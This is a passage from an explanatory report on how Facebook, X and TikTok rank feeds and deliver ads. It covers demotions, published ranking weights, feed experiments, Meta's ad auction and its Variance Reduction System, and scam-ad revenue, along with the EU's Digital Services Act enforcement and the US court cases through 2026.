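Leerssen identifies demotions by the order of operations. Facebook's software first produces a relevance score, and separate processes then lower it for reasons such as suspected spam or hate speech. A regulator can treat the first score as the baseline and the later cut as the demotion. A company should then be able to say whether it demoted a post, although it will struggle to say how many readers the post lost, since early reactions affect later reach. European law now requires notice of demotions. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes a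 2024 ruling in which an Amsterdam court applied that duty to X, formerly Twitter.

Leerssen acknowledges that his method leaves out the weights used to score posts. When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, it reduced the reach of a great many posts by changing their initial scores. No individual post received a penalty, so no one was due a notice. Leerssen worries that a law limited to cuts made after scoring might encourage companies to build controversial measures into the scoring itself. Meta's move from a general rule on borderline content to personalised ranking might be an example, though Meta explains it as giving users what they prefer.

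He still thinks demotions deserve special safeguards, because a company can aim a demotion at a single speaker or opinion, whereas a change in weights affects posts only through the reactions they attract. That seems right about the risk of censorship, but the weights probably have more effect on what billions of people read.

### What Twitter and X released

Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) introduced "system cards" that describe the ranking steps, along with lists of signals and predictions. Meta groups the predictions by how often it uses them, but it doesn't publish the weights. Meta says less about the signals for problematic posts, to avoid helping people evade detection.

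Twitter went further in March 2023, when, under its new owner Elon Musk, it released much of the code for its recommendation system and published the weights separately. Replies counted far more than likes or retweets. In the first version, summarised by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Twitter soon revised the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed a reply with a weight of 13.5, so its value fell from 54 likes to 27.

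Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the published formula the most important part of the release and the first such formula from a major platform. Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them on privacy grounds, so outsiders couldn't run the system to find out why it had recommended a given post. It also withheld most of the code for detecting rule violations, which helps determine which posts are demoted. The released code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan warned that this didn't mean two to four times as many readers, because reach also depends on how people respond.

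X released a new version of its ranking code in January 2026, and Musk promised an update every four weeks, as PPC Land reported. The system predicts each user's reactions with a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's AI company. X withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so the public knew less about them than it had in 2023. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said nobody could use it for an audit.

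X responded to some of this in August 2026 with a release ten to fifteen times larger. It covered the main ranking system, the filters and the parameters for valuing user actions, according to a Hungarian report, PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. At the same time, X began testing a tool that lets users check whether it has limited their posts, according to Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool*. The tool mostly gave aggregate statistics in raw data files, which Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) described as hard for ordinary users to understand. In September, X began notifying users when local law had reduced a post's visibility, according to Washenko (2026), in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*.

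### What experiments on feeds have found

Published weights would show what a company rewards but not what the rewards do to readers. For that, researchers have to compare feeds.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. They recruited about 800 users and collected the tweets at the top of each person's ranked feed, along with those the same person would have seen in chronological order. The participants then rated both sets without relying on memory. Among the political tweets, 62% of those chosen by the ranking system expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the ranked political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones.

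Participants slightly preferred the tweets the system chose overall, but not the political ones, which left them feeling worse about their political opponents. The researchers also ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured tweets that people already agreed with, so asking users what they want doesn't fully solve the problem. The study measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether the effects last.

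*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on lasting effects, run with Meta during the 2020 US election. It included more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented. A randomly chosen group got a chronological feed for three months, while the others kept the normal one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw far fewer uncivil posts, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no measurable effect on their political knowledge or on their political attitudes, including hostility to the other party.

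During the study, Meta changed Facebook's normal feed by introducing dozens of emergency measures around the election, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that these measures reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group. The finding that ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources may therefore apply only to those few unusual weeks. This criticism weakens the result on attitudes less, although nobody knows what the comparison would have shown with the ordinary settings. Outside researchers needed Meta's cooperation to run the experiment at this scale, and Meta could change the system while they ran it.

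Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested changes to feed ranking without the platform's cooperation. Their browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved them up for some participants and down for others. On a 0 to 100 scale of feelings towards the other party, participants who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer, and those who saw more became about two points colder.

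The two results are compatible. Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking system, which removed some harmful material but let in more of another kind. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of one kind of post. The two-point shift is small, but it took only ten days, and it is not known whether it would fade or build up over years.

None of the three experiments can test the Polish party's complaint that the ranking weights had changed what politicians wrote. Changing the feeds of a few thousand readers gives politicians no reason to write differently. If this effect is real, it also reaches people with chronological feeds, so comparing them with people who have ranked feeds would miss it. The harm from ranking could therefore be larger than the experiments suggest, though the evidence for this effect is mainly the parties' own account.

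### How ranking scores

Demotion and the choice of weights differ enough in formal accountability to need separate scores.

| Feature | Demotion | Choice of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Partly. Meta's list of categories has shrunk sharply since 2021 | No at Meta. Twitter published its weights in 2023, and X withheld them in January 2026 |
| Notice with reasons | Partly. X is testing a tool, and European law requires notice | No. Users learned of Facebook's main changes from leaks |
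| Appeal | Mainly where European law requires it | No |
| Outside review | Little. The Oversight Board has no power over ranking | Partly. Academics have run experiments, but nobody outside has a standing right to examine Meta's weights under its own rules |
| Published measurement | No figures on how accurately Meta demotes posts | No, since there is no stated rule to measure against |

Meta publishes a quarterly report on the most widely viewed posts on Facebook. The report gives outsiders some idea of what the ranking system produces, but it doesn't show whether Meta applied its demotion guidelines correctly. Facebook has studied that question internally. In 2021 an employee warned that one type of demotion was less accurate than it should be, partly because the system relied on web addresses. The public learned of the warning through Haugen's documents.

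## How ad delivery works and what rules apply to it

After Meta ranks the posts in a reader's feed, it adds ads chosen in a separate auction. The auction uses its own formula, and advertisers supply one of the numbers in it.

### The ad, the audience and the delivery

Suppose a warehouse company advertises packing jobs on Facebook. The ad it writes has to meet Meta's Advertising Standards, which ban scams, illegal goods and a few legal products such as sex toys. Meta reviews ads before they run and can reject them.

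The company also chooses an audience. On Facebook, an advertiser can pick people by age, location or any of more than 1,000 other attributes, upload a list of names, or ask Facebook to find users similar to those on a list (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, *Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). After ProPublica reporters bought housing ads in 2016 that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", Facebook later settled several lawsuits by agreeing that advertisers could no longer target housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Since January 2025 Meta has required US advertisers to label ads for all financial products and services, so that the same limits apply to them.

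During delivery, Meta decides which people in the company's audience see the ad. If the audience is every adult within 20 miles, for example, Meta chooses among those adults. The company influences this choice only indirectly, through settings listed in Meta's *Bidding*, such as its budget and the result it wants. Meta has published a great deal about what an ad may contain and a fair amount about whom an advertiser may target, but very little about how it chooses who in the audience sees the ad.

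### The auction

Whenever a reader's feed has room for an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads whose audience includes that reader. The ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click or a job application. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this reader is to produce that result. The quality score is Meta's estimate of how good the ad's text and images are.

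The first part of the formula resembles the feed's weighted sum, except that the bid takes the place of the weight that Meta chooses.

Say the warehouse company bids $10 per application. Meta's software predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women who see the ad will apply. To keep things simple, the quality score is zero, and the only rival is a phone ad with a total value of $0.15 for every reader.

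- For a man, the job ad is worth $10 × 0.02 = $0.20, so it beats the phone ad.
- For a woman, it is worth $10 × 0.01 = $0.10, so she sees the phone ad.

Only men see the job ad, although the company excluded nobody. With a quality score of zero, the ad wins when the bid is higher than $0.15 divided by the action rate. That threshold is $7.50 for men and $15 for women, so any bid between the two reaches only men. A quality score of $0.06 would raise the ad's total for women to $0.16, which is enough to reach them too. Real predictions differ from person to person, so a real campaign's audience would probably be mostly rather than entirely male.

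Even if Meta correctly predicts that women are half as likely to apply for a job, the women who would have applied never hear about it.

Equal predictions don't guarantee an equal audience either. If men and women are both 2% likely to apply, the job ad is worth $0.20 for everyone. But if cosmetics companies have pushed the value of the top rival ad to $0.25 for women, the job ad loses every auction for a woman.

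The advertiser would struggle to discover any of this, because Meta usually bids on its behalf out of an overall budget and doesn't report the individual bids or what each viewer cost.

### Testing delivery with real ads

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of enabling housing discrimination. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its ad delivery played a part. Ali and colleagues tested whether it did by buying ads as ordinary customers. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which users saw millions of times, and varied one feature at a time while keeping the chosen audience the same.

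The researchers first ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the smallest budgets and under 45% men at the largest. This fits the cosmetics example. If other advertisers compete harder for women, a small budget buys more views from men than from women.

An ad's content had a much larger effect. With the same target audience and budget, a bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% men on average, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% women. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures partway through, the audiences almost completely reversed within an hour, while men and women kept clicking at about the same rates.

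Facebook's software therefore seemed to be analyzing the pictures themselves, without waiting for people's responses. To check, the researchers made typically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a blank white square and could not tell them apart. When they offered these ads to all US adults, the audience was still roughly 60% men for the masculine pictures and about 45% men for the feminine ones.

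Race was harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it to advertisers. The researchers used North Carolina's voter register, which records race, and uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Facebook does report the region where people saw an ad, so the researchers could infer a viewer's likely race from that. They couldn't classify the roughly one-tenth of viewers who were outside the chosen regions.

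The next test used ads for eleven real types of job, each with five different pictures, all aimed at the same audience at the same time. In the most extreme cases, lumber job ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% women, and taxi job ads reached one that was 75% Black. Competing advertisers' bids can't explain these gaps, since every ad faced the same competition for the same people. The audiences for housing ads also varied by race, though not in an obvious direction. The audience for luxury rentals was about 73% Black, while the audience for cheap houses for sale was close to an even split.

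The researchers ran these ads themselves and didn't claim that every lumber company's ads are delivered the way theirs were. They also didn't treat every skew as wrong, and few people would object if men saw more ads for bodybuilding. But US federal law prohibits discrimination in marketing jobs, homes and credit.

The findings also point to a weakness in the audience rule Facebook had just adopted. An employer that can't target by gender has a broader audience, which gives Facebook's software more room to choose who in that audience sees the ad. Facebook had argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads", which was difficult to maintain after these experiments. Meta (2023) later conceded that, even without targeting, people's interests and activity could affect which demographic groups an ad reaches.

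### The housing settlement

The Justice Department took up the housing complaint and sued Meta in June 2022, and the two sides settled immediately. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, records a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta. More importantly, Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), software that adjusts the delivery of housing ads, and volunteered to extend it to job and credit ads.

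VRS compares two shares for each group:

- The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of everything the chosen audience was shown recently. Meta counts every ad that members of the audience saw in the past 30 days and works out what fraction of those views belonged to the group.
- The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the views of this one ad.

The variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

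variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, and women get 60% of an ad's views and men get 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. About a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to restore the balance. For the hypothetical warehouse ad, which only men saw, the variance is 0.5.

VRS reduces the variance by applying a multiplier that raises or lowers the advertiser's bid. A multiplier of 1.6 would raise the warehouse company's bid for women to $16, which makes the ad worth $0.16 and beats the phone ad. The real system has no access to an individual viewer's race or gender when it adjusts a bid, so it predicts from a summary of the viewer whether a higher or lower bid would narrow the gap.

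The settlement set numerical targets. For example, Meta had to keep the variance by gender at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81% of them. Every four months, Meta gave its figures to the consulting firm Guidehouse, an outside reviewer that Meta had proposed and the Justice Department had approved. Guidehouse had published five reports by the end of 2024.

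This was far more accountability than Meta's feed ranking has ever had, but the reviewer, Guidehouse, had a narrow job. It recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied. It had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information on costs. Meta also paid Guidehouse's fees.

### What outsiders found about VRS

Imana and colleagues compared ads with and without VRS, which Guidehouse did not do. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched VRS on. None of the ads was about housing, so the experiment did not deprive anyone of a home. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it.

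That is good evidence that VRS makes audiences more alike. It is weaker evidence that VRS matches them to the right baseline, because outsiders can't see the eligible ratio. The researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the VRS ads themselves, which assumes the system works as intended.

However, ads with VRS reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost about 12% more, an expense Meta passed on to advertisers. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product ad, both groups saw less of the ad than they did without VRS, so more equal delivery in those cases did not help the people who had been missing out.

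Meta applied a weaker version of its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to job and credit ads. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair-product ad without VRS, 43–44% when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, and 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. Meta had extended VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily and had not published any targets for them.

Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement. It counted views rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also counted every ad equally, whatever its size, so Meta could have met the 81% race target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. In the sample of political ads they used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. They had no evidence that Meta did this, but the targets would not have prevented it.

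*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the legal group Upturn, suggested asking users which job, housing and credit ads they want and acting on the answers, instead of relying on the platform's idea of relevance. The man who would happily work in a lumber yard but never sees the job ads has no other way to correct Facebook's guess about him. He can delete some of the interests Facebook has inferred, but he can't see or change an inference that he is *not* interested in something.

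Another option is for advertisers to run separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. Imana and colleagues found that this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at lower cost. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) tested a version on Google for a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses. The agency wanted half its audience to be women, but Google's delivery had consistently favoured men. Splitting the budget reduced the skew, at some extra cost. US advertisers can't do this for housing, job or credit ads, because platforms don't let them target those ads by gender. The ban protects people from biased employers, but it also stops employers from correcting skewed delivery, so only the platform can fix it for these ads.

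Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. That September, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta's help page still had special categories for employment, housing and financial ads. These categories limit how advertisers can target ads, but they don't commit Meta to any level of variance in delivery.

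### Scam ads

Fraudulent ads break Meta's published rules on ad content, but how many people saw them depended heavily on decisions about delivery and revenue that Meta had not made public.

According to internal documents that Reuters began reporting on in November 2025, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads every day. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the prize-winning articles.

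Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspected scammers more through what staff called "penalty bids". The size of the penalty isn't public. If, for example, Meta counted only half of a suspect's $10 bid, an ad with a 2% action rate would be worth $0.10 and lose to a rival ad worth $0.15. The suspect would have to bid more than $15 to win.

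The penalty works much like demotion in the feed, except that it brings in more money for each ad that gets through. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. People who saw the remaining ads could not know that Meta's software had already marked the advertisers as likely frauds.

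Personalisation made the problem worse. Users who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because the software treated the click as a sign of interest. This follows from the auction formula, since a person who has fallen for one fake investment has a high estimated action rate for the next.

According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would lose the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million over six months. Another document put Meta's income from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion over six months, more than the company expected to pay in any settlement with regulators.

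Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, and said the 0.15% was not a hard limit. He also pointed to a 58% fall in users' reports of scam ads over 18 months. Leaked documents do tend to be selective, and an internal planning estimate may well be too high. But Meta declined to give a corrected figure, and even half the estimate would be about $8 billion a year.

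A second investigation, in December 2025, concerned China, whose companies advertise on Facebook to people in other countries. Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese ad revenue came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that to 9% in the second half of 2024. After what a document described as "follow-up from Zuck", managers asked the team to pause, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

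When Taiwan made Meta verify its advertisers' identities, Meta's delivery system showed the ads blocked there more often to users elsewhere. According to an internal document, the revenue had been "rerouted" to other countries, and the harm would move in the same way.

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Santa Clara County in California did so in May 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reported in September that three users who said they had lost money to crypto schemes had also sued. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reported that in October Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. Its attorney general accuses Meta of helping to create the ads as well as profiting from them. When Horwitz had earlier placed test ads promising 10% a week, Meta's AI tool offered to improve them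 with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads. That number can't settle the dispute, because it counts separate ads, while the figure of 15 billion a day counts views. Nobody outside Meta can say what fraction of scam ads the company catches.

### What ad libraries show

Meta launched the Ad Library, a public database, in 2018. Anyone can search it by keyword for ads on Meta's platforms. Other companies have built similar libraries, and European law now requires large platforms to keep one.

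An ad library lets people check what ads contain. A journalist can look up a politician's name and find fake endorsements, and a company can see what its competitors promise. Meta also publishes spending and audience figures for political ads, which is why Imana and colleagues used political ads as a stand-in for housing ads.

It is much less useful for studying delivery. The entry for the warehouse company's ad would contain its text and picture, but not Meta's estimated action rates for men and women, the competing bids or the ads that lost. Researchers have had to buy their own ads to learn how an ad reaches one group and misses another.

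Meta can also influence what people find when they search its Ad Library. In 2024 Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching the library for scam ads as a simple test of enforcement. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted any fraudulent ads they found. Internal documents described the goal as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and Meta later added the method to a playbook for other countries.

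Stone said this was not misleading because Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did protect some people in Japan. But a regulator's search is useful only as a sample of everything on the platform, and Meta had removed such ads more thoroughly from what regulators would search than from the rest.

### How ad delivery scores

Housing ads in the US need a separate column, because for a few years a court settlement gave them protections that other ads lacked.

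| Feature | US housing ads under the settlement | Other ads |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Yes. Numerical limits on variance by gender and estimated race | No. Meta extended VRS to job and credit ads without publishing targets |
| Notice with reasons | No. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS changed their bids | Partly. Facebook tells users why they see an ad, but researchers cited by Ali and colleagues found the explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading |
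| Appeal | No. People can't contest the absence of an ad they never saw | No, for the same reason |
| Outside review | Partly. Guidehouse checked Meta's arithmetic, and court oversight was due to end in June 2026 | Little. Academics buy test ads, and journalists have relied on leaks |
| Published measurement | Yes, in Guidehouse's reports | No. Meta's estimates of scam revenue became public only through Reuters |

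## What laws, courts and leaks changed

Meta volunteered little of what outsiders know about its ad delivery. It limited skewed delivery of housing ads after a federal lawsuit, and the estimates of its revenue from scam ads came from leaked documents. A European Union law has also covered both ranking and ads since 2023.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people in the EU the right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes or demotes their posts. It also sets duties for ranking and advertising, most of which apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

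Article 27 comes closest to regulating the choice of weights. Platforms must list the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions and explain why some matter more than others, but they don't have to give numbers. A platform could truthfully write that comments matter more than likes whether a comment was worth two likes or thirty. In the earlier example, the kitten photo and the bicycle post swap places once a comment counts for more than three likes, so a reader couldn't tell from that statement which post would rank higher.

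Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, roughly the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. A chronological feed would qualify. The option only helps people who find it and can keep it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back to the personalised feed, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect users' choice. A feed without profiling isn't clearly better either, since the chronological feed had mixed results in the 2020 election experiment.

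Articles 34 and 35 are broader. Each year the largest platforms must assess "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content, threats to elections and harm to users' mental wellbeing. They must consider whether their ranking and ad systems add to those risks, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. Each platform pays an independent auditor to check its compliance.

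The last two provisions help outsiders examine platforms for themselves. Article 39 requires a searchable public repository of ads, showing who paid for each ad, which groups it targeted and how many people it reached. Like Meta's Ad Library, the repository need not include bids or predicted reactions. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks. The detailed procedure for those requests took effect only in October 2025.

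### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission made its first final decision against a company under the DSA in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and that its ad repository was opaque and unreliable. IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes the third breach, which was that X's procedures hindered researchers seeking data.

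Two of the three breaches concerned the tools that outsiders need to study a platform, and none concerned how X ranks posts. The fine was lower than expected, and the Commission did not base it on the revenues of Elon Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). On the same day, the Commission closed a case about TikTok's ad repository after TikTok made binding promises to improve it.

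The Commission later fined Temu €200 million and accepted its plan to comply, Euronews reported in October (*Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). Temu is an online marketplace, so the case offers little evidence about social media feeds.

The cases on ranking have moved more slowly. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company can contest, about features of TikTok that encourage compulsive use. It faulted TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night, and wanted it to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks and adapt its recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design'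 a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

Meta received similar findings about Facebook and Instagram in July, and NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reported that it could be fined billions of euros. Later that month the Commission objected to TikTok's settings for minors. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that if 16- and 17-year-olds made their accounts public, TikTok could recommend their videos to any user.

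The most direct challenge to ranking came in November 2026, when the Commission accused TikTok of leading users down "rabbit holes", in which watching a sad or diet-related video brings more of the same to their For You feed. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believed this was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules. They analysed around 20,000 with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and one official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

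The Commission said refreshing the feed helped only briefly and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. It wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch a video. TikTok said the findings "distort our platform's architecture" (*EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026).

These were the fifth preliminary findings against TikTok, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) complained that the company had yet to face far-reaching consequences. This is partly because investigators spent two and a half years building their methods and because TikTok now has the right to examine and answer the evidence.

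Meta's cases suggest that content rules are still easier to settle than rules on ranking and ads, even when one law covers all three. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make its complaints systems easier to use (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). Three days later it issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam ads. A complaints form is simpler to fix than an ad auction, and fixing it costs Meta less revenue.

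### Risk reports that companies write themselves

Articles 34 and 35 rely on each platform to describe its own dangers first. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok did this in its 2025 report. TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of similar videos, or "rabbit holes", could harm people even when each video complied with its rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also included dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, so people outside TikTok can't tell from these ratings how it rated rabbit holes.

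TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is software that spaces out similar videos. The report does not specify how much repetition the software allows. TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk was medium. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so these removals can't show whether it works.

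TikTok probably had better evidence, because it could presumably compare users with and without protections against repeated exposure. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had withheld these protections from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

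Meta's reports have a different weakness. The European Commission noted in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had identified scam ads as a risk, and that the risk then stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram. Meanwhile, Meta's staff were privately estimating scam revenue in detail. A company can meet the duty to report every year while the risk it describes stays the same. Enforcing the duty to reduce the risk depends on a regulator willing to check, and the Commission took until December 2026 to issue these findings.

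### Section 230 and recommendations

US law starts from the opposite position. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. The colleague in the botched presentation clip could sue the man who wrote its caption, but a court would almost certainly dismiss a claim against Facebook.

Courts extended this protection from hosting posts to recommending them. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's software had promoted Hamas content to people likely to be interested in it. A federal appeals court ruled that arranging and distributing other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 applied. The chief judge disagreed in part, reasoning that a suggestion to connect with someone is Facebook's own message. The Supreme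 Court declined to settle the issue in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed such as Facebook's. The First Amendment protects that expression from government interference. The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

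Weeks later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used *Moody* against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video TikTok had recommended to the girl. The court reasoned that if a company's recommendations are its own speech, they aren't information provided by someone else, and Section 230 doesn't cover them. It added that its answer might have been different if the girl had found the video through a search.

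*Anderson* binds federal courts in only a few states. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court held that Section 230 still protected Facebook's ranking from a suit over a racist mass shooting. The two rulings conflict on what the statute means, which leaves platforms with a trade-off. Insisting that its ranking expresses its own judgment strengthens a company's defence against regulators but weakens its defence against people like the girl's mother. Saying that its feed simply reflects what users do has the opposite effect.

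### The trials over platform design

Other plaintiffs have avoided the issue by suing over features the companies built, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. They argue that these features would be harmful whatever the posts contained. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted a version of this argument, found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million.

The larger award that month came in New Mexico, where a jury reached a $375 million verdict after finding that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August a judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, Moon (2026) reported in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*. The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for a teen mental health fund and to change how its apps work,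 according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

The two judgments total $942 million. Investors seemed unmoved, as Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) noted, and Meta had earned about $60 billion in profit the year before. The judgments amount to less than six days of that profit, so the order to change the apps may matter more than the money.

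In October 2026 a different New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion, about five months of profit. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target ads, and it concerned Meta's public statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech rather than design. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the judge identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years. The jury had found almost 44 million violations, which would have brought a penalty of about $219 billion at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. The judge reduced the penalty to about $570 per violation.

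Meta says it will appeal. New Mexico's attorney general expects that to take three or four years, with interest accruing at 15% a year. The state wants an independent monitor, but the judge has not yet decided whether to appoint one. If he does, New Mexico would gain a form of continuing outside review, though he could limit it to privacy.

### The risk to lawful speech

Meta's chief legal officer called the $25 billion case an attempt to impose "a tax on speech", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). That phrase poorly describes a case about Meta's own promises to users. It fits laws on ranking better, and Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer then at Stanford, made the argument carefully in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021).

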